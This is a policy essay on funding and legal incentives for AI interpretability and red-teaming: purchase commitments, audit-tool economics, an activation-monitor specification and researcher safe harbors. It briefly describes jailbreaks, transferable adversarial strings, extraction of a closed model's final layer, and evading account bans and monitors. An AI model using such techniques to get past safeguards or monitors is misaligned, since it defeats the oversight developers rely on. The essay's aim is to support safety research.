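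MSF objects that GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund and that a lower price might have been enough to attract them. Kremer and colleagues answer that paying too little was more dangerous than paying too much. If donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638, cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would have been worthwhile only if the chance of losing the suppliers was below 1.5%. If they could have bought one for $150, the threshold would have been 25%. This defence of a generous price depends on knowing that the product works and what else the money could buy, and a government buying interpretability tools would know neither.

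### Close and distant products

Kremer and colleagues distinguish technologically close products, for which most of the research is finished, from technologically distant ones. This distinction affects almost every term of an advance market commitment.

| | Close product | Distant product |
|---|---|---|
| Investment still needed | Mostly production capacity | Research, then capacity |
| What the supplier knows and the funder doesn't | Its production costs | Whether the technology is likely to work |
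| Specification | Fairly easy to write | Hard to write, so buyers' willingness to pay is an important check |
| Saving money for later suppliers | Encourages competition | Weakens the reward for being first |

The pneumococcal advance market commitment (AMC) is weak evidence that an AMC would produce a tool that reliably finds hidden goals in AI models. Such a tool is a distant product, and AMCs for distant products remain mostly theoretical. The pneumococcal AMC was good at expanding manufacturing capacity, which matters less for software because copies cost almost nothing. Each audit would still take expert time and computing.

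Buyers might also fail to screen out useless products. A health ministry wants fewer sick children, so it has little reason to pay for a useless vaccine. But an AI developer may want a clean report, so if developers paid part of the price and chose among approved tools, they might prefer the one least likely to find problems.

Politics tends to favour products that are nearly finished. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with such products lobby harder than those with an early idea, and that politicians want results before they leave office. Companies also lobby for a specification that fits their own approach and excludes their rivals'. A large AI developer might press for one that its internal tools already meet. Kremer and colleagues suggest offering several AMCs together, some for quick successes and others for distant targets.

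### Other promised rewards

Governments and companies have promised rewards in other forms, and these are easier to judge with the same distinction in mind.

A *priority review voucher* rewards a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected or rare disease. The voucher entitles its holder to a government review of a different drug in about six months instead of ten, and the company can sell the voucher. One recently sold for $205 million (FDA Law Blog, *Enough Will They-Won’t They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs*), and in autumn 2026 Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell another for $190 million. The FDA has awarded 63 vouchers for drugs against 47 rare childhood diseases (Fierce Pharma, *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*). Only four of those diseases had an approved treatment before the programme began (Pharmaceutical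 Technology, *FDA seeks permanent future for rare pediatric priority review vouchers*).

Some of those drugs might have arrived without a voucher. The FDA once opposed renewing the programme, partly because it saw no evidence that vouchers had led to new treatments (Pink Sheet, *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*). It suggested that exclusive marketing rights might work better, but now wants the programme to be permanent. Everson (2026), in *A rare opportunity*, reports that investment in rare-disease companies has risen since Congress renewed the vouchers in February 2026, but this is only a before-and-after comparison. The renewal law requires a study of whether the vouchers work, according to Akin's *Congress rallies to extend rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program*.

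A separate voucher scheme run by the FDA's commissioner has done worse. The agency shelved it in November 2026 after experts repeatedly questioned how officials chose the winners (Barrie 2026, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*). Agencies that offer a valuable reward need to publish the criteria for earning it.

Vouchers would work poorly for AI. They are valuable only if companies must wait for a review, and the United States does not require reviews of new models. If it did, rewarding a safety tool with a voucher would shorten the review of some other model, perhaps a dangerous one.

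The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives a company the exclusive right to sell a drug for a rare disease for seven years, in addition to the tax credit that Arbel cites. Companies have since brought hundreds of such drugs to market, compared with a handful in the previous decade, though advances in medical science may explain some of the increase. Many of the drugs are extremely expensive. Exclusive rights to an inspection method would have the same drawback as a patent.

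Britain's antibiotic subscription is a more useful model. Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, but a company paid by the dose earns little from a drug that is rarely used. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however much doctors used them, and it later extended the approach across the UK. Both drugs were already on sale, so the first contracts can't show that subscriptions lead to new antibiotics.

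Amodei warns against consulting a scan too often during training, which suggests that interpretability tools have a similar problem with overuse. Unlike a subsidy for every audit, a fixed annual fee would not encourage heavy use.

Frontier, a fund that Stripe, Alphabet and other companies started in 2022 with $925 million, promises to buy permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Its first large contract, in 2023, was to buy 112,000 tonnes of removal from Charm Industrial for $53 million, or about $470 a tonne. Deliveries run until 2030, so it is too early to judge the result. Frontier pays younger companies in advance for small amounts and accepts that some will fail. So even a fund set up to make purchase commitments uses something close to a grant when the technology is far from ready.

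### What an audit tool would have to earn

Suppose that a company could develop a tool for auditing AI models at a cost of $40 million, all of which it would have to spend now. The tool has a 20% chance of working and would be ready in five years. The company's investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere. To break even on average, the company needs

profit on success = cost × (1 + r)ᵗ / p = 40 × 1.1⁵ / 0.2 ≈ $322 million

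where r is the annual return, t the number of years and p the chance of success. The $40 million would have grown to about $64 million in another investment, and because only one attempt in five succeeds, a success has to earn five times that much.

Spread over 200 audits, this is about $1.6 million of profit on each, after the cost of doing the audit. That figure holds only if all the money arrives as soon as the tool is ready. If customers instead bought 20 audits a year for ten years, with the first payment a year after the tool was ready, the profit on each would have to be $2.6 million. A subscription of about $52 million a year would be worth the same. Twenty audits a year is plausible, since it is three or four for each of the six companies in the White House accord.

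The required profit depends heavily on how distant the product is. Each row below assumes the same $40 million cost and 10% return.

| Chance of success | Years until ready | Profit needed on success | Profit per audit, if 200 are paid for at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | $61 million | $0.3 million |
| 20% | 5 | $322 million | $1.6 million |
| 20% | 10 | $519 million | $2.6 million |
| 10% | 5 | $644 million | $3.2 million |

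The government would pay a promised $322 million only one time in five, so the average payment is $64 million in five years' time. If the government can borrow at 3%, that is worth about $56 million today, or $16 million more than a $40 million grant. For the extra money, the government avoids paying for failure and may attract a company that has better reasons than a grant committee to think its idea will work. The extra money is wasted if the company would have worked just as hard on a grant.

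The company also has to believe the promise. If it sees a 25% chance that a future Congress will refuse to pay, it needs $429 million instead of $322 million. The donors to the pneumococcal AMC addressed this by putting their pledges on the World Bank's balance sheet. The childhood disease vouchers are less secure. Congress has usually renewed the programme for only four years at a time and let it lapse in 2024, so a developer facing five years of research could reasonably ignore a reward that might expire in three.

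Direct research funding can reduce the size of the promise. A $20 million grant towards the tool would halve the profit needed, to $161 million. Kremer and colleagues regard advance market commitments as a supplement to direct funding.

### A specification for today

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends AMCs for interpretability but does not propose a specification. Of the goals that outsiders can check now, detecting a chosen concept in a model's activations is the closest to a product. A specification for an activation monitor might read:

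> The monitor runs on a named open model and detects conversations in which the model is helping with a cyberattack. It catches at least 90% of them and wrongly flags no more than one harmless conversation in 10,000. It meets both limits on conversations the supplier has never seen, including some that hired attackers wrote to evade it. It adds no more than 1% to the cost of running the model, and it catches more attacks than the best monitor of similar cost that reads only the text.

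The limit on false alarms has to be strict. Suppose a service handled a million conversations a day and 50 of them involved real attacks. A monitor that just met the specification would catch 45 of the attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly a third of its warnings would be correct, and staff could check all 145 flagged conversations. If the monitor instead wrongly flagged one conversation in 100, staff would have about 10,000 to check each day.

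If the specification did not include the comparison with text-only monitors, a supplier could meet it without examining activations, which would be fine for security but would do nothing for interpretability. Requiring the monitor to read activations would mandate a method through procurement. With the comparison, the buyer pays for looking inside the model only where doing so helps.

Such a monitor counts as interpretability in a narrow sense, since it uses the model's internal computations but doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. It is also close to existing technology. Researchers have trained probes for years, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on activations. An AMC would therefore mainly pay for engineering and wider use, much as the vaccine AMC did. That could be worthwhile for hospitals or public agencies that run open models but have nobody to build monitors,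 but it would be a poor way to fund basic discoveries.

Under a more ambitious AMC, the funder could buy audits from a tool that finds planted flaws in the same kind of hidden test a contest would use. But finding planted flaws would still be a surrogate endpoint, and the AMC could commit hundreds of millions of dollars to it. The funder could limit the damage by retesting the tool every year with flaws planted by new teams and stopping payments if it failed, but the supplier would demand a higher price for accepting that risk.

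AI model designs may also change a lot in five years. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that becomes useless because scientists have wiped out the mosquitoes that spread the disease. Similarly, a tool built for today's model designs could meet its specification after those designs are no longer used. The specification should therefore require the tool to work on models in use when it is delivered, although that makes success less likely and raises the reward needed.

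### Who would buy it

Frontier developers are the obvious customers for an audit tool, but they have a reason to choose one that finds few problems. Outside auditors are better placed to choose, and the accord has created some demand for their services, but they depend on developers for fees and access to models. An insurer that covered the harm from a model's failures would have the strongest reason to want an accurate tool, if insurers were willing to sell such cover on a large scale.

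Government agencies are the most practical first buyers. They bear some of the harm when a system they use fails, and they can make access to the model a condition of the contract. If an agency bought an early version of a tool, tried it on its own systems and published how often it helped, later buyers would have evidence they couldn't get from a supplier's demonstration. Because the tool would be unproven, the purchase would work partly like a grant.

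### Paying more for interpretable systems

The memo's procurement preference would apply to the AI systems themselves, not to audit tools, and would count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds 15% to the opaque bid, it rises to $11.5 million and loses, but if the agency adds only 5%, it rises to $10.5 million and still wins. The percentage therefore decides who gets the contract, and nobody has a sound way to calculate it.

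The preference depends on a ranking that doesn't exist yet, as the Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges. The memo's other proposals, for research funding and joint projects with companies, are meant to make ranking possible eventually. But the memo presents the preference as an interim policy for while interpretable and opaque systems compete, and the preference can't be applied until that research makes ranking possible.

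An agency that tried to rank systems now would probably reward the wrong things. It might favour a company that had labelled many features, although the labels could be wrong, or one that explained its model clearly, although the explanation could be false. Companies would then spend money on labels and explanations. The agency could also make a mistake by choosing a system that really was more interpretable but made more errors at the job.

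Agencies could instead favour bids that offer access to the model, because they can check whether they have it. A bid would score higher if the contract let the agency or its chosen auditor record activations, install their own monitors and test the exact version in use. A promise to keep that access after updates would also raise the score. Agencies wouldn't need to decide which model is best understood, and outside researchers could try new methods as they appeared. Developers of closed models might refuse if the contracts were small compared with their commercial sales, so agencies would have more influence if they wrote the same access terms into all their large AI contracts.

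## Legal records and surveys: safe harbors for researchers and companies

Grants, prizes and purchase contracts pay people to look inside AI models. But a company can sue or ban an outsider for doing so, and a developer that examines its own model may create evidence against itself. A safe harbor reduces these risks. The term covers three different protections.

| Protection | Who receives it | What they must do | What they avoid |
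|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher protection | Outsiders who probe somebody else's system | Act in good faith and report flaws responsibly | Lawsuits, prosecution or loss of an account |
| Self-reporting protection | A company that finds a fault in its own conduct or product | Disclose and correct the fault quickly | Part of the penalty |
| Compliance defence | A company that follows a recognised practice | Prove that it followed the practice | Some lawsuits after something goes wrong |

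### How security researchers won protection

In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat the watermarks it planned to use against copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded. Before they could present their paper in April 2001, the industry warned them that they might be breaking the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. They withdrew the paper, went to court, and presented it that August after the industry said it wouldn't sue.

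Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and since 2015 its rules have included an exemption for good-faith security research. Supporters must ask to renew it each time, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly newsletter, lists four petitions to do so in the current round. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office plans to renew every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so security researchers will probably keep theirs until October 2030.

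The other main threat was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. A company could argue that anyone who broke its terms of service had no authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning tests that avoid harm and whose results are used mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

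Companies and agencies can also give researchers permission to test their systems. A *vulnerability disclosure programme* sets rules for testing and usually includes a promise not to sue people who follow them. A *bug bounty* also pays people for the flaws they find. In the Pentagon's first bounty, in spring 2016, about 1,400 people registered and found 138 valid flaws in under a month. The Pentagon's permanent disclosure programme began that November and had processed 50,000 reports by March 2024.

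### Research that leaves no record

In a survey that a US government working group published in 2016, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But the question was about disclosure, and someone who distrusts a company may still do the research, then keep the result private or publish it without warning the company. The survey also couldn't reach people who had avoided the field.

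The Pentagon's figures show that many people will report flaws when invited, but not how many flaws they would have found and reported anyway. The promise not to sue came with publicity, a place to send reports and, in the first trial, money, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Court files mostly record disputes over research that somebody had already done, as Felten had.

None of this evidence measures research output. Companies adopt safe harbors at different times, so economists could compare how many independent studies are done on their products, much as Kesari compared states that adopted breach laws at different times. Someone would still have to judge the quality of any additional studies.

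### Two promises for AI researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending these protections to AI. Researchers often test a model with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, but most leading developers' terms of service prohibited them. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Several developers already had safe harbors, but these mainly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

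The proposal asks developers for two voluntary commitments. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would no longer be the only judge of whether they acted in good faith. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would also protect their accounts, for example by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers or by giving researchers a proper appeal after a suspension. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its own safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left its coverage somewhat unclear.

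One objection to safe harbors is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that criminals would gain nothing, because the legal promise protects only people who can later show that they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. This is convincing for lawsuits, which happen afterwards, but less so for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to cut off somebody who is asking how to make a weapon. It would help if universities vouched for people, but this could leave out independent researchers without such connections, and favouritism is one of the problems the proposal is meant to solve.

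Their evidence comes partly from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out everyone who was deterred from starting.

### What the Copyright Office decided

In 2024 several groups asked the U.S. Copyright Office to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems from Section 1201. The office refused. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright, but finds that Section 1201 isn't what prevents it.

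The groups had named three barriers. The office considered whether getting past each one counts as breaking a lock:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account is using a valid password. Most courts that have considered the question don't regard this as circumvention, even if it breaches a contract.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many prompts a user can send in a given time. Researchers who space out their prompts are obeying the limit.
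- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak is a prompt like any other, and the system processes it in the same way. It may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without disabling it.

The office also concluded from the evidence of harm that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, but it didn't report any fear of copyright law. Midjourney banned another researcher twice, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project.

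The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because it implies that common AI research techniques don't violate Section 1201 on their own. The refusal may therefore have removed more legal doubt than a narrow exemption would have. But it doesn't protect researchers from a ban or a breach-of-contract claim. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

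### Promises from industry

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. HackerOne sells testing services, so it gains if companies invite more testing.

The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A hospital that built a chatbot on another company's model could authorise tests of its own software, but not of the model. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that, according to HackerOne's chief legal officer, the Justice Department's policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research either.

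Frontier developers have kept tighter control over outside research. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects a network of outside testers and assigns them to projects. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, security researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit is sensible for a security hole, which one demonstration can prove, but it would be a bad rule for research on why a model misbehaves. Such research takes many repetitions, as it did when Karvonen and colleagues traced Gemma's coding mistake.

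A law could require a safe harbor from companies that won't offer one voluntarily. In August 2026 Latvia's defence ministry was consulting on a statutory safe harbor for security researchers, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress already encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

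### Which interpretability work needs protection

Most interpretability research doesn't need these protections. People who train probes or sparse autoencoders on an open model such as Gemma run it on their own machines, so they have no account for a company to suspend. Longpre and colleagues say this freedom is one reason outside testing has concentrated on Meta's Llama models. The groups that petitioned the Copyright Office cited research on open models but gave no example of anything hindering it. Open models still come with licences, though, and Llama 2's licence ends a user's rights if they use the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

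Legal protection matters when researchers test whether a finding from an open model also holds for a closed one. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the internals of open models to find strings of odd-looking text that defeated the models' safeguards, then showed that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT. Terms of service tend to prohibit that second step, as well as attempts to work out a closed model's internals from its responses. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20, using details that the company's service returned along with the text. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder, and a promise not to sue wouldn't have prevented those changes.

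A safe harbor protects only the access researchers already have, so it doesn't give them a closed model's activations. Safe harbors would therefore probably increase the amount of interpretability research only slightly, although they cost the government almost nothing. They would mainly help by letting outsiders check whether results from open models apply to the products people use.

### When finding a flaw makes things worse

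Developers have all the access they need to their own models but have legal reasons not to inspect them too closely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and a flawed model has a 5% chance of causing an accident for which a court would award $100 million. Without an inspection, the developer's expected damages are 0.10 × 0.05 × $100 million = $0.5 million.

Now suppose an inspection would always find the flaw, but engineers could repair it only half the time, and the developer would release the model either way. If the victims' lawyers could prove that the developer knew about the flaw, the court might award $300 million. Expected damages with an inspection are then 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 300 = $0.75 million, so the developer would pay for an inspection and increase its own liability. If s is the chance of a successful repair and k is how many times larger the damages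 are when the developer knew, an inspection reduces expected damages only when

(1 − s) × k < 1

If k is 3, repairs must succeed more than two-thirds of the time. This is a particular problem for interpretability because its tools may reveal a fault that nobody knows how to fix. They also produce false alarms. A natural language autoencoder might describe a model as planning to deceive its user when the model had no such plan, and that description would be damaging in court.

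A responsible developer would hold back a model it knew to be dangerous, and courts can punish companies for failing to look for dangers. But a court is unlikely to blame a developer for skipping a method that experts don't yet trust. A safe harbor that kept damages at the ordinary $100 million would cut expected damages after an inspection to $0.25 million, and victims would still receive compensation.

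### Small confessions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic search, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can escape the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already required, so companies get the reduction only for what they find through voluntary checks.

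*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies reported with those the EPA found through its own enforcement. The reported violations were mostly minor and were more likely to involve paperwork than pollution. Companies may have been reporting minor violations and hiding serious ones, but the study can't confirm this because nobody can observe the violations they hid. The exclusion for serious harm would also have removed some of the worst cases.

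Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) was more positive, finding that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and had fewer accidental releases. Regulators also inspected those facilities less often, and the improvement suggests that the lighter scrutiny was largely justified. The two studies are compatible, since a company that reports a missing form may also be improving its compliance more broadly.

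An AI regulator that copied the policy should expect many reports of trivial faults. To discourage them, it could give the discount only to developers that describe how they searched and what else they found. The EPA's exclusion for required monitoring would suit interpretability well, because if the law required behavioural tests but not interpretability, only a developer that went beyond the tests would earn protection.

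### Reporting to an agency that can't punish

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by offering leniency to pilots who reported mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it has since received more than two million. It removes names before sharing any of them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

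That number shows that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient. It doesn't show how much safer the reports made flying, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. NASA itself warns that voluntary reports can't measure how common a problem is.

Anonymity would be much harder to arrange for AI. One pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a useful description of a strange internal mechanism would probably reveal whose model it was. NASA's independence is easier to copy. The federal AI center proposed in H.R. 9363 would have no power to make or enforce rules, so developers might be willing to tell it about worrying results. However, the bill would restrict regulators' use of what companies share, while the FAA can use pilots' reports to change procedures for everyone,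 and reports lose much of their value if nobody can act on them.

### A defence for following recognised practice

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a defence when customers sue them for careless security after hackers steal the customers' data. To qualify, a company must have had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company doesn't have to report anything, and the defence can defeat the claim entirely. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given AI developers a comparable defence if a licensed private body had certified their models.

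Such a defence could keep a poor interpretability method in use long after researchers had stopped using it in their own work. Suppose running a listed method saves a developer $10 million in expected damages. The developer will keep running it as long as it costs less than $10 million, even if it finds nothing. A better method that isn't on the list would give the developer no legal protection. And if the listed method has removed most of the developer's liability, the developer has less reason to pay for a method that finds more flaws.

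American courts have traditionally been wary of accepting common practice as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A compliance defence gives companies certainty about their liability, but it gives up the pressure to adopt useful devices before they become common.

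Ohio's law gives companies one year to catch up after a framework changes, but this guards against outdated methods only if the body responsible for the framework keeps revising it. An expiry date is a stronger safeguard because the defence ends unless officials decide that the method still deserves it. But if the deadline is too short, a developer planning a two-year research project can't rely on the protection. A 2015 US law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks, and *Policy Pulse* reports that Congress extended this protection only from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

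Lawmakers could instead leave the choice of method open and protect any developer whose method had recently found a set share of the flaws planted in a model for a blind test. New methods could then qualify as soon as they passed. But planted flaws are still a poor guide to accidental ones, so a developer could gain a legal defence even if its method missed accidental flaws. A vaguer standard, such as "reasonable" use of interpretability, would avoid that problem but leave developers unsure whether they were protected until a court ruled.

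### Who pays when the harbor works

Critics object that safe harbors excuse harm. This objection is weak for researchers, because they are protected only if they avoid harm, and malicious users remain liable. It is more serious for companies that report their own faults, because a lenient regulator may forgive conduct that deserved a penalty. To address this, the EPA excludes violations that cause serious harm, takes back the profit from a violation and requires the company to repair the problem.

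A defence like Ohio's is the hardest to justify. Customers whose data hackers stole lose their claim because the company followed a framework, even if the framework was poor. Supporters reply that many companies would otherwise do very little about security, and that preventing some breaches is worth more to customers than the right to sue after every breach. That could be true of data security, where the frameworks describe measures that engineers understand fairly well. No comparable framework exists for interpretability, so people harmed by a model could lose their claims without gaining any safety.

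American law already encourages repairs without excusing harm. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the change to prove that the company was at fault, but can still sue and win on other evidence. A similar rule could stop courts from increasing damages because of an experimental inspection, provided that the developer had promptly given the results to a regulator and hadn't ignored a clear warning. Victims could still recover their losses, and developers would have less reason to fear inspecting their models.
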